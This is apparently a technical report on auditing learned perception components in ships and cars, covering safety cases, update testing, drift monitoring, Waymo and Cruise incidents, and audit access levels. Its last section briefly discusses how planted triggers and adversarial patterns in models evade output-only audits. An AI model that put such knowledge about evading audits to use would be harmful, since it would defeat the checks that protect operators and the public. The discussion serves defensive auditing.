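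This view is hardest to apply to camera images. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a person can see which examples determined the result. But an opaque network still calculates the similarity, and two patches that it treats as alike may not look alike to a person.

Whether an operator should accept an opaque model over a readable one depends on the component. A planner or an engine monitor works with distances, speeds and temperatures, so the supplier should have to show that an opaque model performs well enough to justify the loss of readability. For a camera detector, the operator will probably have to accept an opaque network and rely mainly on tests. Explanations can improve those tests, but the operator should not accept a poor detection rate because the explanations are good.

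### Finding faults, investigating accidents and approving a system

The evidence for explanations is strongest when they are used to find faults. An engineer can treat a heat map as a suggestion and then test it. If the map highlights a boat's wake, for example, the engineer can film a kayak at rest, which has no wake. If the detector still finds the kayak, the map was misleading and the engineer has lost an afternoon. If the detector misses it, the engineer has found a weakness that the average detection rate did not show. Even an unreliable explanation can be useful in this way, provided the engineer tests it.

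Accident investigators also need explanations, but they can often get better ones from records. In the Tempe case, the NTSB worked out what had happened from the classes and predicted paths that the software had stored, without any heat map. A network that goes directly from images to a path may not produce these intermediate records. Investigators can instead run the same software version on the recorded inputs, if the logs contain them, and change one thing at a time. If the software commands braking once they remove the glare from the video, they have good evidence that the glare contributed, provided their editing did not alter anything else. They can use a written explanation that the model generated at the time to decide what to test, but should not report it as the cause in their findings.

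Explanations need the most care during approval, because the supplier usually chooses which ones to show. If the heat maps for the small-craft detector fell on the right object in only 10% of cases, a supplier with 5,000 craft in its test set could still show 500 good ones. The assessor or operator should pick the images at random, making sure to include night scenes and misses. For a miss, someone has to mark where the craft was so that the software can explain the low score there.

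Explanations can support a limited claim in a safety case, such as that the detector recognizes a kayak by its hull and paddler and does not depend on the wake. The heat maps should first pass the randomization and painting-out tests, and trials with a stationary kayak should agree with them. Heat maps cannot support the supplier's claim of a 98% detection rate, which has to be measured by counting the craft that the detector found and missed.

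## Which documents let an auditor trace a safety claim to its evidence?

Counting the craft that a detector found and missed produces a number. Whether it supports a claim about safety depends on which version of the detector the supplier tested, on which images, and how much warning the ship needs. A safety case records these connections. It has four parts, which for the small-craft detector could be:

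- The claim is that the officer on watch gets enough warning of small craft.
- The context is this ship, at no more than 10 knots, on this route and within the ODD.
- The argument is that the alarm sounds before a craft is closer than 600 metres, and that the officer and the ship can avoid it from that distance.
- The evidence is the records of staged approaches, timed responses and turning trials.

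The argument divides a claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test or record to support. Many engineers draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so an auditor can dispute one branch at a time. For example, an auditor might accept the turning trials but find that there were too few staged approaches. Without the argument, the auditor would have to guess which claim each test report was meant to support.

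### The documents that AMLAS leaves behind

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a learned component. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages. At each stage, the developers fill in a template for part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What the developers do | What an auditor can ask to see |
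|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component, and the requirements that apply |
| 2. Requirements | Turn those into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The measurable requirements, and checks that they match the original ones |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect the data | Data requirements with reasons, three datasets, a log of their collection and processing, and validation results |
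| 4. Training | Train several models and choose one | The model, the development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on new data | Test results, any formal proofs, and reasons for the choice of data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test it in the real system | A log of deployment assumptions, a report on the hardware and software, and integration test results |

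Of the three datasets in stage 3, developers use the development data to train models, the internal test data to compare them, and the verification data only when they consider a model ready for release. People outside the development team should manage the verification data. The more models a supplier compares on the internal test data, the more likely it is that the best score is partly due to chance, so the operator should ask which dataset the 98% came from. Verification data deliberately includes many difficult cases, so a detection rate measured on it would not predict the rate at sea either.

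Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, software that recommends treatment for sepsis, and automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction. Paterson and colleagues regard the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. An AMLAS safety case covers only the machine learning component, so the ship or vehicle needs a wider safety case.

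### From a missed stop sign to a test result

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, requires developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements and to set pass or fail criteria for every test. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a camera system that detects road signs.

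The hazard is a car that drives past a stop sign. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each one and how far the car needs to stop. They arrive at three requirements for the component:

- It must detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
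- It must report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of misses or the car's speed, so an auditor could not reproduce the 95% or the 80 metres. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 73 metres at 60 mph and 96 metres at 70 mph, so 80 metres would be too short for a motorway. The 95% is also ambiguous, because a detector that detected 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detected the other one would satisfy it if the developers pooled the frames.

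The second requirement is worded worse. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read as allowing false detections in 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues use the same example but clearly set the limit at 1%. At 30 frames per second, even a 1% limit would allow 18 false detections a minute, so the car has to compare several frames before it brakes.

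For testing, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one measure, mean average precision, and requires a score of at least 0.90 out of 1. The score rises as the detector finds more real signs and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough.

A detector could pass this test and still fail two of the car's requirements. If it found the sign in 90% of frames, all of them taken within 80 metres of the sign, and made no false detections, it would score 0.90, but the car needs 95%. It could also fail the position requirement if the car judges distance from the size of the box. A box 10% too small in height and width would overlap the correct box by 81%, but it would make a sign 80 metres away seem about 9 metres farther away than it is.

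Hawkins recognizes that developers have to justify the threshold, and asks them to show that any box that fails the overlap limit also fails the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the reverse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres out fails the overlap limit.

### The data and the fog test

The same score of 0.90 must hold across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins derives five data requirements from this. The images must resemble those from the car's camera, show signs used in the United Kingdom, have boxes around the whole sign even where something hides part of it, include equal numbers of each sign, and cover every viable combination of conditions.

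The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that the dataset lacks. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the numbers. An auditor should record this merging as a departure from the requirement for equal numbers of each sign.

The six conditions can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. Covering every class in every combination would take at least 74,304 images, so the dataset would miss many combinations even if its images were spread evenly. Some combinations are unrealistic, but the developers need to list the ones they excluded. They find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

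People outside the development team create the verification data, including difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. In Hawkins's result, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call their version of this result illustrative, so it should not be taken as a real product's performance.

The developers would then claim that the detector is robust to fog. But a haze level of 0.5 does not specify a visibility in metres. If it means that half the light from a sign 80 metres away gets through, the visibility is about 350 metres, and drivers sometimes meet much thicker fog. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but gives no human score for comparison. Hawkins suggests, as one remedy, restricting the system to a certain level of fog, so that the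 developers could make a narrower claim and support it fully.

### What Bureau Veritas asks to see

Bureau Veritas lists 18 documents for a ship's machine-learning system in its guidance note NI692. Four describe the operation, including the operational design domain (ODD) and the degree of human oversight. Five cover risk, two cover data, two cover the model, three cover the development of the complete system, and two cover its monitoring and maintenance.

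The supplier gives the operator an evaluation report and a record of the model's design, origin, version and limitations. The operator writes its own validation report, lists the hardware and software the system needs, and sets the scores at which automatic safeguards take over. NI692 does not specify whether the supplier or the operator should write the description of the operation or the first risk assessment, so the contract should. NI692 also requires a record of any conflict of interest, such as a data provider who also helps to evaluate the model.

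Bureau Veritas must agree to the acceptance criteria for the running system. It may reject them, and gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example it might consider insufficient. This gives an auditor more to check than the MASS Code, which has no pass marks, but the auditor must still read the numbers carefully. In the sample evaluation report, the detector's boxes overlap the labelled ones by 0.77 on average, against a required 0.75, but the lowest score is 0.69. If that score came from night images, the average would hide the most important problem for the report's fictional ship. Another sample reports that people succeeded in 100% of their attempts to interrupt the system, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Ten successes in ten attempts would still leave room for a failure rate of up to 26%.

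NI692 excludes cybersecurity, language models, software based on fixed rules, and the integration of learned components into larger systems. Because it does not cover integration, a supplier could submit all 18 documents for a detector without explaining what an autopilot does when a detection box disappears for three seconds. The operator's validation should include compatibility with the wider system, but NI692 gives no method for testing it.

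### Three other approaches

DNV, another classification society, starts with the whole system. In an example from DNV's *AssuranceOps*, the claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog depends on both the vision model and the navigation system. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) explains that under DNV-RP-0671, DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, each company produces an assurance module for its own part, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. The detector's supplier might promise an alarm by 600 metres when visibility is above 2 nautical miles. The shipping company could then rely on that promise in its own module, but not for lower visibility.

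UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous products. UL states that the standard does not set pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without showing that its vehicle is safer than any particular benchmark.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has developed an approach called learning assurance. Conventional development often follows a V-shaped process, in which each design step has a matching test. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped version that adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. A separate final check confirms that the developers used the right data correctly throughout.

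| Approach | Who writes | Who checks | What is measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0671 | Each company, for its own part | The companies check that their parts fit together. DNV's outline names no fixed assessor. | The thresholds that the companies attach to their claims |
| UL 4600 | The developer | The developer's own experts and an independent assessor | Indicators that the developer chooses |
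| EASA learning assurance | The company that applies for approval | Independent verifiers of the data and learning, then the aviation authority | Performance against the system's requirements, on test data and again on the aircraft's hardware |

EASA is still turning its guidance into rules. In 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

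### Following one sentence back to its source

In the invented example, the supplier claims that the detector finds 98% of craft. To audit that claim, the operator has to trace it to its evidence through five links, any of which can break.

| Link | What to ask for | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| From the sentence to a test result | The test report, with counts | The supplier left out craft below a certain size |
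| From the result to a test set | The hash of the images and labels, and the rule for choosing them | Someone changed the labels after the test |
| From the result to a model version | The development log and the hash of the model file | The supplier tested a different version |
| From the tested model to the installed product | Integration test results and settings | The supplier compressed the model or raised the alarm threshold |
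| From the result to a requirement | The requirement and the reasons for its threshold | The test measured something else |

Suppose the hashes reveal that the supplier tested version 2.0 but installed version 2.1, which it had retrained to find more small craft at night. DNV warns that safety cases often stop matching the system when people maintain them by hand. The operator therefore asks the supplier to run the new version on the same 5,000 craft:

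| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by day | 4,500 of 4,500 | 4,410 of 4,500 |
| Found at night | 400 of 500 | 460 of 500 |
| Overall | 98% | 97.4% |

The supplier's sentence is now false, but the new version may be better for this ship. If half the craft the ship meets are out at night, the expected detection rate rises from 90% to 95%.

The test results still do not support the safety claim, because the officer needs an alarm before a craft is closer than 600 metres, and the supplier counted boxes in images without recording the distance to each craft. The operator could accept a narrower claim that version 2.1, with the settings installed on this ship, found 4,870 of the 5,000 labelled craft in a named test set. The operator needs results from staged approaches to check the 600-metre requirement.

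Tracing a claim back to its evidence can't reveal evidence that the supplier left out. The auditor should also start from the failures, for instance by picking 20 of the 130 misses at random and checking whether the safety case covers them. If several show kayaks beside a breakwater and the safety case doesn't cover breakwaters, the supplier has either overlooked a weakness or chosen not to discuss it.

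### How a safety case can mislead

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open, and an independent adviser still supported their work.

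Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. People who have to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson would have them look for ways it is unsafe. The supplier of the small-craft detector could make the same mistake without being dishonest, since an engineer who wanted support for the claim could stop at 98% and never check the day and night results separately.

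Defenders of safety cases have tried to include objections in them. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that people writing a safety case record specific doubts, which they call defeaters, along with the evidence that answers each one. For the detector, a doubt might be that most of the night images show the same few boats. That doubt would stay open until the supplier counted the boats, and a manager could not sign the case without seeing it.

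There is some evidence that this helps people judge more fairly. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on it. Students were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling them to be fair did not reduce their bias. Engineers who review a safety case have more expertise, but also more at stake, so they may respond differently.

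Independent review, the other common remedy, is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. The scope of the review matters as much as the reviewer's independence. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, a UL 4600 assessor may work for the developer and mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The people most exposed to confirmation bias therefore make the most important judgements. An operator should want at least one outside reviewer with the expertise and authority to reject the argument itself.

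It is much less certain that safety cases prevent accidents. For a 2017 report to NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits of safety cases. This kind of research can show why engineers value them, but not how many accidents would have happened without them. Paterson and colleagues are still using case studies to evaluate whether AMLAS is practical and produces a clear safety case.

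An operator can at least test its reviewers. It could plant ten errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a wrong model version or a missing test condition, and ask a reviewer to find all the mistakes. If the reviewer finds six of the planted errors and 12 real ones, the case probably contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, eight still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, but a wrong version number is much easier to notice than a type of boat that nobody thought to test.

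## How is a component checked after delivery, updates and accidents?

Even an error-free safety case covers only one version of a detector, and the supplier may replace that version within weeks. The operator then has to find out how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Why an approval covers one version

When a supplier retrains a network, almost every parameter may change while the code stays the same, so a reviewer has no changed lines to read. The release note might accurately list 3,000 added night images but omit that a kayak the old version scored at 0.52 now scores 0.48, below the alarm threshold of 0.50. Retraining on the same images can also produce such differences, because training usually starts from random numbers and uses the images in a random order.

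A document on AI in vehicles, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before a controlled release. An operator should apply the same rule to any other change that affects the network's input or how its output is used, such as new camera firmware or a different alarm threshold.

### When the rules call for a new check

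Under paragraph 5.2.2.4 of the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, a ship should have an additional survey after major modifications to its autonomous or remotely operated systems. These may include updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. Because that list omits accuracy, a supplier could argue that a retrained detector needs no survey if it runs as stably as the old one, even if it finds fewer kayaks. A flag administration could disagree, since the list gives only examples.

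The Code calls for a re-evaluation of the concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how it will operate, after any software change (8.2.5). If changed assumptions, systems or equipment alter the document, the relevant part of the risk assessment should be repeated, and the flag administration may decide how much work that involves (6.4.2). Retraining a detector could easily leave the document unchanged, and so not lead to a new risk assessment. An operator can address this by including the detector's tested performance for each type of craft in the document, so that a worse result changes the document and leads to a new assessment.

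For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates, keep track of the approved software versions, and determine before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. With a learned component, the manufacturer can determine this only by testing. If the update does affect something approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The United States has no such approval step. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

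### Comparing two versions of the detector

Suppose the ship in the invented example runs version 2.1 of the small-craft detector, which found 4,870 of the 5,000 craft in the test set, or 97.4%. The supplier now offers version 2.2, which finds 4,900, or 98%. The operator asks for the result for each craft under both versions:

| | Version 2.2 found | Version 2.2 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
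| Version 2.1 found | 4,820 | 50 | 4,870 |
| Version 2.1 missed | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Total | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |

Most of the craft don't help the operator choose between the versions, because both versions found them or both missed them. Of the other 130 craft, the new version alone found 80 and the old version alone found 50. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 130 would be equally likely to be found by either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. This calculation, McNemar's test, assumes that the craft come from separate encounters. The new version is therefore very probably better on this mix of craft.

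The operator should still look at the 50 craft that the update lost:

| Craft | Number | Version 2.1 found | Lost | Gained | Version 2.2 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaks | 200 | 180 (90%) | 32 | 4 | 152 (76%) |
| All others | 4,800 | 4,690 (97.7%) | 18 | 76 | 4,748 (98.9%) |

Kayaks make up only 4% of the test set, so the average rises even though the detector has become much worse at finding them. A ship that met five kayaks a day would go from missing one every two days to missing more than one a day. Many of the extra boats the updated detector finds might be yachts and motorboats that also show up on radar, so the officer would probably have noticed them anyway. On a route with many kayaks, the operator should refuse the update.

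Before the test, the operator and supplier should agree on the largest loss they will accept for each type of craft and on a list of past near misses that every new version must detect. If only one small group looks worse, the operator should test it again on new images before rejecting the update, because the difference may be due to chance.

The operator can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, with only the old one connected to the alarm. Staff need to review only the moments when the two disagree, instead of labelling hundreds of hours of video. This review will not reveal craft that both versions miss, so the operator still needs staged approaches. An operator with several ships can install the update on one first and keep the old version ready to restore.

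### Watching for distribution shift

Performance can also fall without an update. A new marina may open, paddleboards may become popular, or the camera's lens may slowly cloud over.

Some warning signs need no labels, such as the average brightness of the images or the number of detections per hour. They are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because fewer detections in November may only mean that the yachts are out of the water. Measures of outcomes are more useful. For the small-craft detector, the safety case depends on the alarm sounding before a craft comes within 600 metres, so the operator should track how often it sounds too late or not at all. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. Its threshold is tied to a particular claim in the safety case, and crossing it means that the claim may no longer be true.

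Suppose the safety case allows for 2% late or missing alarms, and that radar or the officer on watch independently records 400 encounters a month. The operator would then expect about eight late or missing alarms a month. If it investigates every month with 15 or more, it would investigate about once every five years even if the true rate were still 2%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, there would be a 63% chance of reaching 15 in the first month and an 86% chance of doing so at least once in the first two.

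This indicator doesn't count kayaks that the camera, the radar and the officer all miss. The update test showed that kayaks also need their own threshold, and because there are fewer encounters with them, a change will take longer to notice. The operator should decide beforehand what happens when the count reaches 15. For example, the ship could slow down at night until someone has found the cause.

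The ADS regulations require manufacturers to submit in-service reports. For these reports, the May 2026 draft guidance includes templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A bus company's supervisors may see many near misses that fall below those thresholds, so the company should keep its own count.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes, but its fleet has repeatedly had faults that testing before release did not prevent. In August 2025, for example, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, cars that had stopped for a school bus now sometimes calculated that they were in its way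 and drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The fault came from combining the new method with the older feature, so a test of the predictions alone might have shown only that they had improved.

Waymo's field monitoring identified an event on 22 September that turned out to be the first known case. Police or school authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A general road test of 100,000 miles would probably have missed the fault. Engineers would have been much more likely to find it by staging encounters with a school bus and varying the traffic around it.

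Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its recall report describes the validation as successful but gives no results. Field data could have provided a quick check. At the earlier citation rate, there was about a 3% chance of two weeks without a citation, so two such weeks would have been good evidence of an improvement, provided that the schools were open.

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more school bus incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That could be true even if the cars still sometimes passed stopped buses, because human drivers do so too.

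In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. But a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation. Waymo could give stronger evidence by using its own logs to report every encounter with a stopped school bus and how many times the car failed to wait.

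### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo's difficulties with roadworks show why a fix needs testing on more than the scenes that prompted it. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognize the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

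Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they detected one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. It did not describe in its report to NHTSA how it tested these changes.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. As of late November, Waymo had no final remedy.

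The June update may have worked well on the roadworks that Waymo's engineers had studied, so an operator should ask for results on layouts the engineers did not use to develop the fix, such as ones with different cone spacing or a fallen sign.

Another recall in November followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The kayak that drops behind a wave poses a similar problem, and an operator could test for both by briefly hiding a person or craft that the system still needs to account for.

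When a software fix is not ready, an operator can narrow the ODD. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An operator can check such a restriction without understanding the network, but the restriction works only if someone can predict where the water will be. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

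Recall notices may also come too late to serve as warnings. Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo finished updating the fleet on 26 December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025. A company that used the same software and relied on recall notices would have learned of the problem more than two years after the first collision. Such a company should have its supplier report these incidents as they happen.

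### What the logs should contain

Under paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions where applicable. The ship should keep these logs for at least 30 days and protect them during an incident. The flag administration and accident investigators can request them. The Code also applies the existing requirements for voyage data recorders, which store data such as the ship's position, radar picture and bridge audio. These recorders were not designed to store a detector's scores or the images it received.

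Thirty days may be too short a time to keep logs. Waymo decided to release its school-bus fix 38 days after the first known event, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would already have lost the recording of that event. Storage is affordable, since a camera that produces 5 megabits per second fills about 1.6 terabytes in 30 days. The operator could keep recordings of near misses for longer and delete most of the rest.

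For each alarm or near miss, the operator needs the images, the detector's scores, the software version, the settings and accurate times. It also needs data from some periods without alarms, or it will have no record of the craft that the detector missed.

UN rules for cars cover two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder, covered by Regulation No. 160, stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving, which Regulation No. 157 requires in cars with automated lane keeping, records events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or asking the driver to take over. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the system missed a pedestrian. UN groups are discussing changes to event data recorders. Japan has argued that more data should not be required just because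 it is available, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and published the findings in January 2024. The logs showed that the software had registered the collion but classified it as an impact on the side of the car. It therefore commanded the car to pull out of the traffic lane, when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, which the software had not established. A camera on the left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but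 did not classify or track her.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise described an update that would keep the car stationary in similar cases. The company estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault. Engineers could have looked for the fault by listing the kinds of collision a car might have and testing what the car did after each one, with a dummy in place of a person.

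Accounts differ on what Cruise showed the regulators. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, it said that the video it saw at a meeting on 3 October had ended when the car first stopped. It had learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

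Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The car had recorded what happened, but the regulators initially depended on Cruise to tell them. After a serious accident, the investigator should choose where the recording starts and ends, and the recording should continue well past the vehicle's first stop.

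### What a replay of the logs can establish

Suppose the alarm sounds only at 350 metres and the ship in the example passes dangerously close to a kayak. When engineers replay the recorded images through the detector, they should first run the same version unchanged and check that the alarm sounds at 350 metres again. If it does not, the log is missing something that affected the alarm. The recorder may have compressed the images, or an overloaded processor may have skipped frames that night.

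Once the replay matches the original event, the engineers can run another version on the same images. If version 2.2 raises the alarm at 700 metres, the update would have given an earlier warning in this case. The engineers would need timed trials to show whether the officer would have used the extra time to turn. A result for one kayak is also weak evidence about other kayaks, and version 2.2 misses more of them.

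A replay becomes less reliable when the software controls the ship. If the new version turns 10 degrees at 700 metres, the kayak should appear in a different part of the next image, but the recording still shows it from the old course. The kayaker might also have reacted to the turn. After the turn, the engineers need a simulation, and their conclusion depends on how well it represents the ship and the kayaker.

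The counterfactual is simpler in the Cruise case, where the car would not have dragged the woman if the software had kept it stationary after the first stop. It is harder to work out whether earlier braking would have prevented the first impact, because that depends on how she would have fallen and where the other car would have gone. Investigators cannot learn from a replay why nobody had tested what the car would do with a person underneath it. They have to interview the engineers and read the design records.

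## What access does an operator need, and who is liable without it?

An operator can verify only what its access to the detector and the supplier's records allows. It needs the recorded images to replay a near miss, and it can check a label only if the supplier lets it see the labelled picture. Access also matters after an accident, when a court may ask what the operator did to find the fault.

### Five levels of access

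For the small-craft detector, an operator might have:

- outputs only, meaning the boxes and alarms
- outputs with confidence scores, and logs of what the detector received and reported
- the supplier's documents and test data
- the network's parameters
- the training data

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. "Black-box" access is to outputs alone, "grey-box" access gives a partial view of the internals, and "white-box" access gives full access to the parameters. "Outside-the-box" access is to documents, data and other background information. An operator can have one kind without another. For example, a company that downloads a published network has its parameters but may know nothing about the images used to train it.

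Access to outputs can also mean either just watching them or choosing the inputs that produce them. An officer who watches the display sees only how the detector reacts to boats that happen to pass, whereas an operator that can feed in its own images can test the cases it chooses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit almost always requires at least the ability to choose inputs, which it compares to crash-testing a car. Access to the parameters is more like being able to inspect every component.

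The table gives the least access that each check needs.

| Check | Least access |
|---|---|
| Staged approaches, timed responses, counts of late alarms | Outputs of the installed system |
| Added rain, glare and sensor faults, simulator searches, comparison of two versions | Outputs for inputs that the operator chooses |
| Finding craft that barely trigger the alarm, painting-out tests of heat maps | Confidence scores |
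| Replay after an accident | Logs, recorded images and the same software version |
| Results by condition, audit of test labels, tracing a claim to its evidence | Documents and test data |
| Assumption register | Documents, and interviews with the supplier's engineers |
| Patterns designed for this network, formal proofs, randomization tests, thorough searches for planted triggers | Parameters |
| Search for test images that resemble training images | Fingerprints of both sets |
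| Errors in training labels, faces and number plates | A sample of the training data |
| Licences and signs of tampering | Source list, access logs and hashes |

The checks in the first two rows show most directly whether an officer will get an alarm in time, and they reveal almost nothing secret. An operator should insist on them before arguing about parameters.

### Where outputs alone fall short

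Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test images do not reveal, such as those caused by planted triggers or adversarial patterns. Software that searches for such patterns works best when it has access to the model's parameters, because it can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the model's score.

Without the parameters, a tester has to estimate those effects by changing the image and running the detector again. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values, so changing them one at a time would take about 6.2 million runs for a single step of the search, or about 17 hours at 100 images per second. Quicker methods exist, but they are less dependable. If the detector reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", most small changes to the image will not change its output.

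Outputs alone also don't show which part of a system failed. Suppose the supplier added a filter that removes boxes close to the shore, to cut false alarms from breakwaters. An operator that saw no box around a kayak near the shore could not tell whether the network had missed the kayak or the filter had removed its box. Retraining the network would fix the problem only if the network had missed the kayak.

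Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite comes from language models, and some of it has little bearing on transport. Retraining a chatbot to uncover hidden knowledge of crime, for instance, has no obvious counterpart in a boat detector. Casper and colleagues also criticize Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Google's claim holds for a detection rate at night, which only tests can measure, but not for a planted trigger.

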